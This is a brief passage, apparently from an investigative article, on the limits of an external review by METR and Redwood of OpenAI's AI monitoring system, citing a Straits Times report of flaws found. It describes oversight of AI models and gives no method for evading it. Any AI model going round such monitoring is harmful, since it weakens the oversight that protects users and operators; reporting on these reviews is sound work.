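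METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring, which ran from 21 July to 11 August and overlapped with this investigation, also had limits. The Straits Times reported in October, in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, that the reviewers had deep access to internal systems but could publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.
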